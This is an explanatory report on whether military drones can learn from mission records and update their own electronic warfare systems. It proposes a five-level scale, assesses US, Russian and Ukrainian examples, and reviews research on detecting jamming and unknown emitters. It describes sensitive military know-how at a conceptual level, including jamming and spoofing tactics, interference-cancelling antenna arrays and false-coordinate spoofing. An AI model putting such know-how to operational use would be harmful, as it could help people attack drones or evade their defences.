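# Military drones that learn from mission data and update their own electronic warfare systems

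## What does it mean for a drone to update its own electronic warfare system?

Electronic warfare is the use of radio and other electromagnetic signals to disrupt an opponent, protect one's own systems, or detect and locate transmitters. Most drones take commands from an operator by radio and use satellite signals to work out their position, and an opponent can interfere with both. Some drones also carry their own signal receivers and jammers.

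Much electronic warfare equipment depends on software and stored descriptions of the signals it is likely to meet. When the opponent changes a signal, those descriptions may stop working. A Ukrainian officer with the call sign "Secret" says in The Kyiv Independent's *Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained* that his unit's ability to bring down a drone sometimes disappears overnight because Russian engineers have changed the drone's programming or hardware.

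The remedy is reprogramming, which means changing an electronic warfare system's stored data or software to meet a new threat. Engineers on the ground have traditionally done this. Cognitive electronic warfare would automate part of the work, using machine learning to help a system recognise signals, choose responses and learn from the results. *Outsmarting Agile Adversaries in the Electromagnetic Spectrum* (Vedula, Tingstad and colleagues, 2023), a study for the US Air Force by the research organisation RAND, describes the goal as aircraft that "learn, reprogram, adapt, and effectively counter threats in flight".

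A drone updates its own electronic warfare system if, for example, it retrains its signal-recognition model while flying over enemy territory. If it instead loads a file its engineers wrote that morning, the system is also updated, but by the engineers rather than the drone.

### Attack, protection and detection on one drone

A hypothetical reconnaissance drone has three pieces of radio equipment. A control link carries commands up from the operator and video back down. A satellite navigation receiver calculates the drone's position. A small signal-sensing payload, in effect a radio receiver attached to a computer, listens for emitters (anything that transmits a signal, such as a radar, radio or jammer).

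Armed forces divide electronic warfare into attack, protection and the detection of signals, which US doctrine calls "support". Attacks on this drone would mostly be jamming or spoofing. Jamming is transmitting interference so that a receiver cannot recover the signal it needs. Secret compares the operator's signal to a song. The crude way to jam it is to play something else through a much bigger speaker, and the cleverer way is to play a second rapper at the same speed as the first, so that the listener cannot pick out the words. Spoofing is transmitting a false signal that the receiver accepts as real. Secret's unit has sent Russian drones false commands while posing as their operator. A false satellite signal makes the navigation receiver report the wrong position, even though the receiver is still working. If the drone carried its own transmitter, it could jam or spoof others.

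Protection is anything that keeps the drone useful despite all this. The drone might change channel, ignore satellite navigation, or fly around the affected area. Some newer drones can navigate without satellites. Ukraine's military intelligence agency has documented a Russian system that compares camera images of the ground with reference images stored on board. A countermeasure is any such response to an emitter, including jamming it in return.

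A drone usually has to detect and identify a threat before it has much basis for choosing a countermeasure. Vedula and colleagues call the traditional method a memory game. The receiver reduces each burst of radio energy to measurements such as average frequency, duration and repetition rate, and the computer searches a library of known emitters for the same combination. If an emitter is missing from the library, the system can't identify it or choose a response that depends on its identity.

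### What an update can change

The library and its associated responses are stored in a mission data file. Of the substantial changes that can be made to the system, editing this file is the easiest. The US Air Force manual *Electromagnetic Warfare Integrated Reprogramming* (2021) defines mission data as what a processor uses to sort signals, warn of threats and trigger countermeasures. Adding one entry can let the drone recognise a jammer it would previously have missed, without changing the program that reads the file.

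Vedula and colleagues point out, however, that the file cannot express a threat or a response that its designers, and the designers of the code that reads it, did not allow for. Suppose a new jammer differs from an ordinary radio only in how its signal changes over several seconds. If the file has no field for that change, no entry can describe the jammer. People who write these files told the RAND researchers that they sometimes add workarounds to make the system behave properly until the program itself is updated.

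Numerical settings are even simpler. One sets how strong interference must be before the computer treats the link as jammed, and another sets how many seconds the drone waits before turning back. Changing a setting can make the drone respond faster or slower, or make it more likely to treat interference as jamming, but it doesn't add a new kind of behaviour.

New behaviour of that sort needs new program code. The code contains the instructions for receiving, identifying and responding to signals, and in US Air Force systems it holds no information about particular threats. Engineers can rewrite it so that the drone takes a new kind of measurement or uses a countermeasure invented after the drone was built. They also have to check that they have not broken anything else.

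A drone that carries a trained model can also update the model's weights, which are the numbers that determine how a neural network or similar model turns a measured signal into a label or a choice. Training sets these numbers from examples. An engineer can check a new entry in a mission data file by reading it, but nobody can check a few million weights that way. A change that helps the model recognise one jammer may also alter its output for other signals.

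A software update cannot overcome the limits of a drone's hardware. It will not make an antenna receive a band it was not built for or an amplifier deliver more power than it can, and a model too large for the onboard processor will not run. Secret's unit has met this limit in the field. Russian and Ukrainian pilots have been moving their video feeds to higher frequencies, some of which his equipment cannot detect or jam. The unit needs new equipment, which can be slow to arrive. One order of twelve took ten or eleven months, and he needed about 150.

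In a software-defined radio, programs control properties of the signal that used to be fixed in the circuits. Vedula and colleagues compare it to a synthesiser that can imitate any instrument in an orchestra. A drone with this technology has more that it can update, but an opponent with the same technology has more ways to produce a signal that no library contains, in some cases a different one with every pulse.

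Reprogramming is only one possible response to a changed threat. The Department of the Air Force also lists taking no action, changing tactics, modifying hardware and buying new hardware. For example, if a jammer covers only one valley, the sensible response may be to fly around it.

### Two meanings of "mission data"

The phrase "mission data" has two meanings. The US Air Force uses it as another name for the mission data file, which goes into the aircraft before a flight. In ordinary speech, it means the data that comes out afterwards. In this report, "mission records" means this second kind of data, which consists of the signals, sensor readings, decisions and outcomes that the drone recorded during the flight.

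A drone that "learns from mission data" learns from mission records, and may or may not end up with a different mission data file. People usually decide whether the records lead to a new file, as the head of the US Air Force's spectrum warfare wing explains in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Spectrum Warfare Wing Boss on the Hunt for Tools to Reprogram F-35*. After the F-35 fighter and other aircraft land, their sensor data goes back to centres in the United States, where engineers decide whether the changes are significant enough to justify an update. Most flight data presumably never leads to one.

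### Five levels of self-updating

The following scale is specific to this report and has no official standing. It ranks changes by how much of the work people do and how closely they have approved the result.

1. People write the update and install it between missions. If they install it near the place of use, it is a field update.
2. People write the update and send it to the drone during a mission, over a communications link. This is an over-the-air update.
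3. The drone chooses among responses that people have already approved.
4. The drone adjusts its settings within limits that people have already approved.
5. The drone retrains a model, or creates a response that nobody approved individually.

At levels 1 and 2, people update the drone, however fast they do it. From level 3 upwards, the drone changes its own behaviour, but at levels 3 and 4 this counts as learning only if the result of one encounter changes what the drone does later. A simple test is to present the same jammer twice. If the drone's second response is the same as it would have been without the first encounter, the drone has adapted to the jammer without learning from it.

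Secret's unit has exploited this. Some drones that lose their signal fly back to the last place where it was stable. The soldiers start jamming and the drone turns back, then they stop and it comes forward again. They can repeat this until it runs out of fuel, because the drone responds the same way every time.

The magazine Intersec (2022) separates situation assessment and decision making from machine learning, which extracts information from prior experience to improve future performance. A drone could assess situations and make decisions very well and still repeat its mistakes. Similarly, Haigh (2026), in *Cognitive Electronic Warfare*, requires a cognitive radio system to learn from its own actions, as well as understand the signals around it and make decisions towards a goal. She also wants it to learn fast enough to matter to the mission, with minimal human supervision.

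Vedula and colleagues use "adaptive" for systems that cope with variations engineers anticipated, such as a known radar whose signal looks odd because its antenna is damaged. They reserve "cognitive" for systems that can retrain or learn during use. The distinction is helpful but a little blurred, since they also describe an adaptive system as revising its library in flight. By the test above, that is learning only if the revised entry affects the next encounter, rather than disappearing once the drone has dealt with the signal. A drone that keeps the entry until it lands but loses it when someone switches off the power has learned within one flight, and will start the next without the revision.

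### One unfamiliar jammer, from first contact to the next flight

Suppose the reconnaissance drone is halfway along its route when the control link fails. The satellite receiver still works. The payload has picked up a strong signal on the control channel that matches nothing in the mission data file. The drone does the sensing at every level, but what happens next differs by level.

| Level | Diagnosis | Change | Check | Delivery | Next flight |
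|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Analysts study the mission records | Engineers add the jammer and a response to the mission data file | Engineers test the new file | Crew load it after landing | The drone recognises the jammer |
| 2 | Analysts study data sent during the flight | Engineers write the same entry in a hurry | Engineers run whatever tests time allows | A radio link carries it to the drone | The drone recognises the jammer, if it kept the entry |
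| 3 | Onboard software | The drone selects an approved response | People approved each response in advance | None needed | The drone makes the same choice, unless it saved the result |
| 4 | Onboard software | The drone moves a setting | People approved the limits, and software enforces them | None needed | The drone returns to the old setting, unless it saved the new one |
| 5 | Onboard software | The drone retrains its model or creates a response | Automatic checks, if the designers included any | None needed | The drone uses the new model or response, if it kept it |

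At level 1, the update comes too late for the flight that needed it. The drone follows its preset rule for a lost link and flies home, and other drones of the same type remain just as vulnerable until they receive the new file. The advantages are that a person has reviewed the evidence and can explain what the new entry is for, and that one update can serve the whole fleet.

Level 2 could save the mission in progress, but it relies on radio, which the jammer is attacking. The drone needs a second link that still works, or it has to fly clear of the interference before it can report the signal and receive an update. It must also be able to tell a real update from a false one, because an opponent who can pose as the operator and send commands might also send software.

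A level 3 drone acts without waiting for anybody. Suppose it meets a jammer, tries another channel, finds that the jammer covers that one as well, and takes a different route, which works. It has learned only if this experience makes it go straight to the other route when it meets the same jammer the next day. This counts as learning even though people approved both responses long ago, since they did not approve the new order of preference.

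At level 4, the drone might shorten the time it waits before treating a lost link as jamming, for example from ten seconds to four, within the three-to-fifteen-second range its engineers allow. It would then react sooner the next time it lost its link, but it would still not have identified the jammer.

A level 5 drone could learn, at least in the limited sense of adding a new category to its recognition model and attaching a response to it. It might also devise a new pattern of channel changes. People may have approved the training method and set limits on what the model can command, but nobody has reviewed the specific update or pattern before the drone uses it. If the drone invents a response, uses it once and discards it, the case still belongs at level 5, though the drone has learned nothing. Vedula and colleagues stress that cognitive systems still need training on data from the old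 libraries, and work far better with good intelligence about the signals in the area.

All five versions of the story assume that the payload could receive the jammer's signal. If the control link uses a band that the payload does not cover, the mission records will show that the link failed and the payload detected nothing unusual. An analyst might suspect a gap in coverage and ask for a different receiver, but the level 5 drone would have only its own failure to learn from.

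## Do any drones do this yet?

Some military drones can already respond to jamming without human help. It is hard to tell whether any of them learn from the experience, because most public accounts come from companies describing their own products or from Russia and Ukraine, which are at war. The best-known American, Russian and Ukrainian examples range from a flight test in which software steered drones around a threat to wartime changes in which people fitted new parts. No one has shown that a drone in any of these examples used one encounter with a jammer to handle the next one better.

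### The DiSCO and Hivemind tests

L3Harris, a large American defence company, and Shield AI, which writes software that flies uncrewed aircraft, have combined three of their products. Distributed Spectrum Collaboration and Operations (DiSCO) collects signal readings from several drones and merges them into one picture of the threats in an area. Hivemind, Shield AI's autonomy software, uses that picture to decide where aircraft should fly. Green Wolf is an uncrewed aircraft that carries signal detectors and a jammer.

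The companies first tried the combination in February 2026, in a simulation that L3Harris (2026) announced on 11 March. In this hardware-in-the-loop test, engineers connected real equipment to a computer that simulated everything else. DiSCO gathered threat data from several drones, and drones running Hivemind used the data to find safe areas and manoeuvre accordingly. The test also included a Green Wolf, a software-defined radio and a communications relay, though L3Harris does not specify which were physical. The emitters seem to have been simulated, since the company promised "actual radio frequency emitters" for the flight test later in the year.

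On 16 July, L3Harris (2026) announced a flight test on a live range in which several drones carried Deceptor, a compact electronic warfare payload. By the company's account, a drone sensed an unknown threat, worked out its characteristics and shared the data through DiSCO. Hivemind, running on board the Green Wolf, then rerouted the drones that were following through a safe zone, with no human intervention at any stage.

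L3Harris does not say whether "unknown" means that the emitter was missing from the system's library, or that its type was on file and the drones only had to locate it. Flying around an emitter is also easier than jamming it. To keep away, a drone needs the emitter's location and a rough estimate of the threat's range, whereas the choice of a jamming signal usually depends on what kind of signal the opponent is using.

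The test belongs at level 3. Hivemind may have computed a new route, but its designers had built in avoidance as a response. A car's satnav works similarly when it finds a detour that nobody planned.

As far as L3Harris describes it, the drones shared data about one threat. The first drone's encounter changed what the others did, so in a loose sense the group also learned something. But if someone had moved the same emitter to the next valley, the drones would have had to find it again, and there is no sign that they would have recognised it sooner or avoided it better.

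The companies published no numbers, so it is unclear how many runs or drones there were, how often the payload missed an emitter or reported one that was not there, or how long the rerouting took. The announcement could describe a single successful flight or the best of a dozen attempts. The companies also do not mention any change to a signal-recognition model, a mission data file or a countermeasure. Shield AI (2026) published the same text on its own site, so it is not independent confirmation. The trade press has not independently confirmed the earlier simulation either. Taylor (2026), in *Electronic warfare autonomy software demonstrated by L3Harris, Shield AI*, attributes the claims about it to the companies.

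On 14 April, between the two announcements, L3Harris (2026) reported that several drones carrying Deceptor had taken part in a US Army experiment, where the system detected and located radio threats, combined the readings from several sensors and jammed the emitters. If the software decided when and how to jam, this is also level 3. If a soldier gave the order, it is below level 3. L3Harris calls the capability autonomous but does not say who authorised the jamming. One of its executives talks about reducing the burden on operators, which suggests that an operator was still involved. The company doesn't claim that the drones learned anything from the experiment.

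DiSCO has also appeared in Britain. L3Harris announced an electronic warfare demonstration there in September 2025, and has published an image of DiSCO on MAST-13, an uncrewed boat owned by the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory.

### The US Navy's Reactive Electronic Attack Measures

Several years earlier, the US Navy had taken on the harder problem of newer radars that can change their signals too quickly for a stored library to keep up. It started a programme called Reactive Electronic Attack Measures (REAM) to counter these radars by adding machine learning to the EA-18G Growler. The Growler is a crewed jet that jams enemy radars.

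According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Vadum to support EW project to counter waveform-agile enemy radar*, the developers wanted systems that could automatically generate countermeasures against new or ambiguous radar signals in near real time, and to assess whether each countermeasure had worked. An aircraft that did all this would be at level 5. It would also be learning if it kept the assessment and used it the next time it encountered that radar.

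REAM started small, with a $7,255,294 contract for Northrop Grumman, the defence company that developed the algorithms, and work due to end in December 2019 (AFCEA, *Northrop Grumman Developing Machine Learning Capabilities for the Navy*). By March 2019 the Navy was asking for money to move REAM out of research and into the Growler. The US Navy's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2019) describes this as an upgrade to the technology and hardware of the jet's Electronic Attack Unit. Congress had added $95.3 million to that year's budget to speed up cognitive electronic warfare and other advanced modes on the aircraft.

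Aviation Today's *Cognitive Electronic Warfare: Radio Frequency Spectrum Meets Machine Learning* gives around 2025 as the target for getting REAM to the fleet. The upgrade that contains it was still in development in February 2025, according to Janes' *USN's Next Generation Jammer aims to field digital-era electronic attack* (2025). The Navy has bought hardware for it, including a $53.1 million order for 30 kits and 22 spares reported in Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Navy contracts with Boeing for EA-18G Growler electronic warfare (EW) avionics upgrades*.

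In March 2026, the Navy placed a further $60.1 million order with Boeing, the Growler's manufacturer. The work should finish by February 2029, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Major avionics upgrades to Navy EA-18G Growler electronic warfare (EW) jet* (2026). Scott writes in *Boeing Contracted for Beowulf MFA Development and Integration* that the money pays for test support, installation on test aircraft and checks that the capability works. The Navy has therefore kept REAM as part of a larger modernisation of the Growler, but the target date passed with test work still on order.

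It is also unclear whether the finished system will learn in flight. The Navy says the algorithms will help the Growler respond to unknown signals on its own. Engineers could achieve that with a model they train on the ground and then freeze, if it works well enough on unfamiliar signals. The Growler might then respond to a new radar in an unusual way, and repeat exactly the same response a week later even if it had failed the first time.

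REAM is for a crewed jet, the Growler, but Northrop Grumman has proposed drones to go with it. In a concept code-named Remedy, the Growler would release a swarm of expendable drones from canisters to act as sensors close to the enemy. Aviation Today reports that the company expected the drones to supply more data for the learning system and to benefit from what its engineers learned on REAM.

### New antennas and radios in Ukraine

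The war in Ukraine has produced more visible adaptation than any of these programmes, and people have done most of it. Russia's antennas are the clearest example. Its Shahed-type attack drones, based on an Iranian design, can navigate by satellite, so Ukraine jams the satellite signals. Russia responded with Kometa, an antenna with several small receiving elements.

A signal reaches each antenna element at a slightly different moment, depending on the direction it comes from. A processor adjusts the strength and timing of each element's signal, then adds the signals together. With the right adjustments, the jammer's signal cancels out and the satellite signals remain. In theory, an array with N elements can cancel interference from N − 1 directions, so Ukraine needs more jammers in more places to defeat an array with more elements.

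Until recently, Kometa antennas commonly had four or eight elements, according to El HuffPost's *Otra señal del rearme tecnológico ruso*. In February 2025, *Ukraine's Defence Intelligence reveals how Russia is upgrading Shaheds* (Romanenko, 2025) relayed a Ukrainian intelligence report that Russia had also begun to use a 12-channel version. By 2026 Russia had fitted the 12-element version even to the Gerbera, a cheap decoy sometimes made from foam or plywood. Ukrainian specialists have since reported 32-element antennas on Shaheds that attacked Kyiv.

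Serhiy Beskrestnov, an electronic warfare specialist who advises Ukraine's president, estimates in Interfax-Ukraine's *Presidential adviser* that because of this, Ukraine needs about twice as many jammers around a Shahed as the 16 it used to need. Livingstone (2026), in *Russia is giving its drones bigger antennas to beat Ukrainian jamming*, gives the same ratio and attributes it to intelligence officials and experts.

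The figure seems to come from the N − 1 rule, not from a count of how many drones got through. In theory, a 16-element antenna can cancel 15 jammers, so it takes 16 to overwhelm it. However, TechRadar's *Russia is upgrading Kometa antennas to 16, 20, and 32 elements* describes the largest version as two 16-element arrays that reportedly work on different satellite frequencies. If so, the antenna can still cancel only 15 jammers on each frequency, but Ukraine may need 16 for each, or 32 in total, the same as for a single 32-element array. In practice, the number also depends on the jammers' power, the terrain and the quality of the antenna's processing. Beskrestnov's broader complaint is that Russia can add elements to an antenna more easily than Ukraine can add jamming sites.

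Kometa reaches level 4 on the scale of self-updating, but only in a narrow sense. People made the antennas larger in a factory, so the drone did not make that change itself. During a flight, though, an antenna of this type keeps adjusting its own settings to cancel the jammers around it, within limits that engineers built in. It does not learn from this, because the settings that cancelled one jammer are useless once the drone has flown past it, and the next drone has to work out its own. Even so, Russia may have more level 4 equipment at war than its reputation for crude drones suggests, since Ukrainian intelligence says that Russian arms manufacturers have ordered more than 100,000 Kometa modules for drones, bombs and missiles.

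The pace of this adaptation depends on factories and suppliers. Beskrestnov says that about a year before the 12-element antennas appeared on the Gerbera, Russia had a three-to-five-month waiting list for Kometa antennas, even for its guided glide bombs. He takes their use on a disposable decoy as a sign that production has grown. According to The Kyiv Independent, Ukraine's military intelligence agency has identified 37 foreign-made components in Kometa modules and says that sanctions are causing supply problems. Romanenko reports that the manufacturers replaced one essential component, an American programmable chip, with a Chinese one.

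Ukrainian teams are developing countermeasures. The commander of one unit, Night Watch, told TechRadar that the unit can build a system to jam a 32-element antenna after studying it. Another group, Fly Group Ukraine, has linked devices that transmit false coordinates. The drone's autopilot then corrects for an error that does not exist and gradually steers the drone away from a city. These are the developers' own claims. In both cases people studied the drone and built the response, with no onboard learning.

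Ukraine has also had to replace hardware. The United States delivered more than 500 Puma reconnaissance drones in 2023, and Russian electronic warfare eventually grounded all of them. According to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine revives its grounded fleet of 500+ US-made Puma drones*, which draws on the Ukrainian outlet United24 Media, the Ukrainian firm Rise Technologies has made them usable again with a new radio system, Palych. It extends the drone's range from 16 to 50 kilometres and lets the operator switch to a frequency band with less jamming during the flight. If software chose among the same approved bands instead, the refitted Puma would be a level 3 drone, so a fairly small programming change could move it up the scale.

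Software changes can arrive much faster, and may explain why some of the countermeasures used by the officer "Secret" stopped working overnight. On the Ukrainian side, his soldiers do the adapting. According to The Kyiv Independent, they identify unfamiliar signals, experiment until something works and share the result with other units. They can't adapt as quickly when they need new equipment. Secret waited ten or eleven months for twelve pieces of equipment that relied on American chips, which he says came from a single factory.

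Secret also keeps a map of Russian flight paths before and after his unit deployed a jamming system. He says the Russians did not expect to lose control of their drones, and that the drones began to avoid his position afterwards. On a map, this would look much like the L3Harris flight test. Secret does not say who or what chose the new routes, but it was more likely Russian planners studying their losses than software on the drones.

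### Does full autonomy include self-updating?

In *Defining Autonomy*, published in mid-2026 by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande wrote that nobody had fielded a drone that could do everything for itself, from planning its route to choosing how to strike. They thought Russia had come closest, with a drone known as the V2U. Defense Daily paraphrased Bondar, a former adviser to the Ukrainian government who studies military AI at CSIS, as saying in a late 2026 webinar that technology for drones to operate with little or no human intervention remained short of its promise.

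Their paper is not entirely consistent, because it later describes Russia as already fielding fully autonomous systems and learning from every engagement. The disagreement may be partly about wording, and may also reflect how little outsiders can see. Verkkouutiset's *Venäjän drooneissa iso muutos*, a Finnish news summary of another CSIS analysis, reports that Ukrainian examiners found drones without the parts for remote control but with enough computing power to recognise objects and make decisions. That is good evidence that no pilot was flying them, but much weaker evidence of how well the software worked. The summary does not mention drones updating their own electronic warfare systems.

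Developers in Ukraine make a more modest claim, and a fair one. "Jack", who programs AI for drones in Ukraine's National Guard, says in Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don't exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* that drones now have "task-level autonomy", meaning they can track a target, help with navigation and guide themselves through the last part of an attack. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Ukraine's Drone Innovation Reversed Russia's Momentum* says the Ukrainian TFL-1 can carry on without its data link once a person has chosen the target. Bondar and Mande do not dispute this, and describe automatic target recognition and navigation assistance as routine in Ukraine.

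Euromaidan Press' *We try anything that can kill more Russians* (2025) reports Bondar's finding that autonomous navigation raised the share of successful attacks from 10–20% to around 70–80%. The article links this improvement to AI models that developers had retrained on combat data. This counts as level 1 because people did the retraining, and the models were for finding targets rather than identifying jammers. Bondar herself attributes the improvement to the drones no longer needing constant manual control and a stable radio link, so the figures don't show how much the retraining contributed.

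Autonomy and self-updating are separate capabilities. A fully autonomous drone could find and attack targets without an operator while running the same software on every flight, and a remotely piloted drone could carry a payload that retrained its signal-recognition model whenever it met a new jammer. Much of the Ukrainian work makes jamming less important by letting a drone finish its task after the link fails. This is often more useful than understanding the jammer, and it gives developers less reason to build a drone that learns about jammers.

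### Which levels has anyone shown?

The table places each case on the scale. "Off the scale" means that people changed the hardware and the drone's software did not choose or learn the response.

| Case | Who reports it | Who or what made the change | Type of change | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight test, July 2026 | L3Harris and Shield AI | Hivemind rerouted the following drones | Software | 3 |
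| US Army experiment, April 2026 | L3Harris | The drones jammed emitters, on unclear authority | Software | 3 at most |
| REAM on the Growler | US Navy and trade press | Engineers are adding algorithms and processors | Both | Aims at 5, nothing shown |
| Larger Kometa antennas | Ukrainian officials and specialists | Russian manufacturers added elements | Hardware | Off the scale |
| Kometa during a flight | Inferred from the type of antenna | The antenna adjusts its own reception | Settings | 4, without learning |
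| Puma refit | Tom's Hardware, from United24 Media | Rise Technologies fitted a radio, and the operator picks the band | Hardware | Off the scale |
| Overnight changes to Russian drones | The Kyiv Independent, from Secret | Russian engineers | Either | 1 when it is software |
| Retrained targeting models | Euromaidan Press, from Bondar | Ukrainian developers | Software | 1, but for targeting |

The evidence is strongest for level 1, partly because some of the evidence about Russian drones comes from the Ukrainian side. Secret gains no prestige by admitting that Russian engineers can defeat his methods overnight, though he and Beskrestnov may have an interest in stressing how much equipment Ukraine needs. None of the cases is clearly level 2. The US Air Force's F-16 tests are more relevant to that level, but those aircraft have crews. The level 3 evidence relies on claims by companies that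 sell the equipment, and there is a level 4 example only if we count an antenna that retains nothing from its adjustments.

None of these cases demonstrates level 5. Armed forces keep their electronic warfare methods secret, so Britain, Israel, China or another country could have such a system without announcing it. Companies, however, have an incentive to publicize what their products can do. L3Harris and Shield AI were advertising their software when they described the July flight, and a drone that had retrained its own model would have been more impressive to announce than one that found a safe route. They didn't mention retraining, which suggests that it probably didn't happen in that test.

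## How does a drone recognise jamming, false signals and unfamiliar transmitters?

The drone's payload first receives a signal, separates it from others that arrive at the same time, and measures it. The computer then looks the signal up in its library and either identifies the emitter or reports it as unknown. An error at any stage carries through to later ones. The camera and motion sensors provide separate evidence of false satellite signals, because their readings may disagree with the false position.

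### From radio energy to a name

The receiver turns the radio waves in one band into a stream of numbers, and a detector finds the parts that stand out from the background noise. Many radars transmit in pulses, and the computer writes a short record of each one. According to *Physics-guided deep metric learning with continuous time embeddings* (2026), a study of pulse sorting, the standard record contains the pulse's arrival time, frequency, duration, direction and strength.

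Pulses from different radars arrive mixed together, so the computer has to work out which ones belong to the same emitter. If it records pulses at 0, 3, 10, 14, 20, 25, 30 and 36 milliseconds, the list looks irregular but fits two radars, one transmitting every 10 milliseconds and the other every 11. Sorting is easier when the radars also differ in frequency or direction, and harder when pulses are missing, stray pulses appear or radars deliberately vary their timing. *BladeSEI* (White, Jones and colleagues, 2026) adds that one software-defined radar could imitate several radars at once, which could lead the computer to count emitters that do not exist.

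Two signals can overlap so closely that the computer cannot measure either one properly. *Blind Source Separation of Radar Signals in Time Domain Using Deep Learning* (2025) proposes a neural network that separates the signals before the computer measures them. In *Analyzing and Characterizing Multi-Source Interference Effects at Jammertest Norway 2025* (2026), Heublein, Cortés Vidal and colleagues instead plot frequency against time and use image-recognition software to draw a box around each source of interference. They first trained the software on 20,000 artificial examples of ordinary transmissions such as Wi-Fi, because labelled pictures of satellite jamming are scarce.

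The computer can then compare the separated signal with a library or pass it to a trained classifier. Some classifiers identify the type of signal, and others try to recognise the individual transmitter. Two radios of the same model have slightly different filters and amplifiers, whose effects on the signal can serve as a fingerprint. White and colleagues warn that the receiver and the surroundings also affect the signal. A classifier may therefore learn to recognise the receiver or the day of the recording, and fail when either changes.

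A drone may need less analysis to detect jamming of its own satellite receiver, since the receiver can check for extra power or a drop in signal quality. These checks miss some jamming. In laboratory trials in *JaGNet* (2025), a receiver's built-in monitor flagged every period in which the jammer used steady tones, but less than 7% of those in which it used frequency modulation. The neural network under test detected at least 99.8% of all the jammed periods.

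Spoofing is harder to notice because the false signal is meant to look real. One clue is that real signals come from satellites spread across the sky, whereas a single spoofer on the ground sends all its false signals from one place. An antenna with several elements can detect this difference, but a drone with a simpler antenna has to rely more on its other sensors.

### Why a new signal gets an old name

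Most neural-network classifiers give each known emitter a score and then convert the scores into probabilities that add up to 100%. Suppose a classifier knows only radars A, B and C, and a new jammer scores 2.0 for A, 0.5 for B and 0.1 for C. The usual conversion, called softmax, raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the total. It gives A 73%, B 16% and C 11%, although the jammer is none of these. *Conditional-Hierarchical Open-Set Deep Learning for Robust Radio Signals Intelligence* (Al-Jarrah and Alsusa, 2026) points out that such a classifier forces an unseen signal into one of the known categories.

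The drone might then use a countermeasure meant for radar A. The mission records would also contain a fairly confident label, so an analyst might not realise that the drone had detected anything new.

Open-set recognition adds "unknown" to the labels a system can give a signal. *Design Principles of Zero-Shot Self-Supervised Unknown Emitter Detectors* (2025) treats detecting unknown emitters as a separate task from identifying known ones. In network security, for example, a detector can flag unrecognised signals so that the classifier does not mislabel them.

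The simplest method is to reject any answer with a probability below, say, 80%. It would work for the jammer above, but a classifier can also give a very high probability to something it has never seen. Gao, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Domain Supervised Contrastive Learning for UAV Radio-Frequency Open-Set Recognition*, build on a method called OpenMax, which looks at how unusual the whole set of scores is:

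1. For each known class, average the scores of the training examples that the classifier got right.
2. Measure how far each of those examples lies from the average, and fit a statistical curve to the largest distances.
3. When a new signal arrives, use the curve to judge whether its distance from the average is extreme for that class.
4. If it is, move part of the class's score to "unknown", and convert the scores into probabilities again.

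In the example, moving 1.6 points from radar A to "unknown" would give "unknown" 54% and cut A to 16%. Gao and colleagues also generate artificial signals, keep the ones that confuse the classifier, and retrain its last layer to treat them as unknown. They leave the earlier layers unchanged, because retraining those too makes the artificial signals easy to tell from real ones and of little use for training.

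A drone can also learn what its own link normally looks like, which lets it detect possible jamming without a list of jammers. In *Learning Self-Awareness Models for Physical Layer Security in Cognitive and AI-enabled Radios*, Krayani (2022) simulated a drone that learned the normal pattern of its command signal and treated departures from it as possible jamming. But harmless changes, such as a new radio setting or an unusual reflection, can also look abnormal.

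### Results in the laboratory and outdoors

The published results look good until the signal gets weaker or the test moves somewhere else.

| Study | Task | Signals | Field recordings? | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White and colleagues | Tell apart 12 radios of the same model | Radar-like pulses sent across an echo-free chamber | No | Score above 0.98 out of 1 with a strong signal, close to guessing when noise was as strong as the signal |
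| Al-Jarrah and Alsusa | Name seven drone types, and separate civilian signals from radar | Recorded drones, simulated ground transmitters | Only the drone signals were recorded | Above 90% for every category |
| Gao and colleagues | Name 20 known classes and flag five unknown ones | Drones and controllers, indoors or nearby outdoors | Partly, at short range | 95.12% on known classes, 96.08% on unknown ones |
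| Heublein and colleagues | Name types of satellite-navigation interference | Live jamming and spoofing in two outdoor areas in Norway | Yes | Nearly 99% within one area, much lower across areas |

The Norwegian result is the most relevant to drones, which often have to work where nobody has collected training data. Heublein and colleagues compared 17 types of model and found substantial drops in performance when they trained in one area and tested in the other. White and colleagues recorded their radios on two days, and heated them for one session to see whether temperature changed the fingerprints. But their published scores come from one receiver channel in one session, so they do not show whether a fingerprint learned on one day still works on another.

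Noise also makes signals harder to recognise. The best model in the chamber test scored above 0.98 when the signal was about 300 times as powerful as the noise. When the signal was only ten times as powerful, the model scored 0.71 for a plain pulse and 0.57 for one that swept across frequencies. Gao and colleagues found a problem that a test using only known signals would have missed. When they skipped the step that cleans up their recordings, their model's accuracy on known classes fell only slightly, from 95.1% to 94.6%, but its detection of unknown ones fell from 96% to 65%.

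The signals they recorded were also fairly easy to recognise. Fifteen of the drone types hovered indoors, five metres from the receiver. The researchers left out the medium- and long-range recordings because some of the signals were too weak to use, and they assumed that only one drone was transmitting at a time.

Al-Jarrah and Alsusa's model separated drones from ground transmitters almost perfectly, but the drone signals were recorded and the ground signals were simulated. The model could have relied partly on that difference to tell them apart. Its small size is more promising. It takes up about 6.6 megabytes, compared with 785 for Gao and colleagues' model, and the researchers ran it on a compact radio receiver with its own processor.

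Better outdoor data is hard to get. *Trends and Challenges in Next-Generation GNSS Interference Management* (2025) explains that the law forbids transmitting interference in satellite-navigation bands, so researchers travel to Jammertest, an organised event in Norway, to record it. White and colleagues say that public recordings of real radar signals are also lacking.

### Why most alarms can be false

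Even a good detector will raise mostly false alarms if new emitters are rare enough. Suppose 1 signal in 200 comes from an emitter that is new to the drone, and the detector flags 95% of the new signals and 2% of the familiar ones. About four in five of its alarms will then be false.

Of 20,000 signals, 100 are new and the rest are familiar. The detector flags 95 of the new signals and misses five, but it also wrongly flags 398 familiar ones. Only 95 of its 493 alarms, or about 19%, are correct.

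The same arithmetic applies to Gao and colleagues' results. About 84% of the signals that their model called unknown were unknown, but five of the 25 classes in the test were unknown, so roughly one signal in five was new. The published figures imply that the model wrongly flagged a little under 5% of the familiar signals. If only 1 signal in 200 were new, about 9% of its alarms would be real. *JaGNet* reports a lower false-alarm rate for jamming, 1.0% on moving routes, but if jamming affected only 1 period in 200, only about a third of its alarms would be real.

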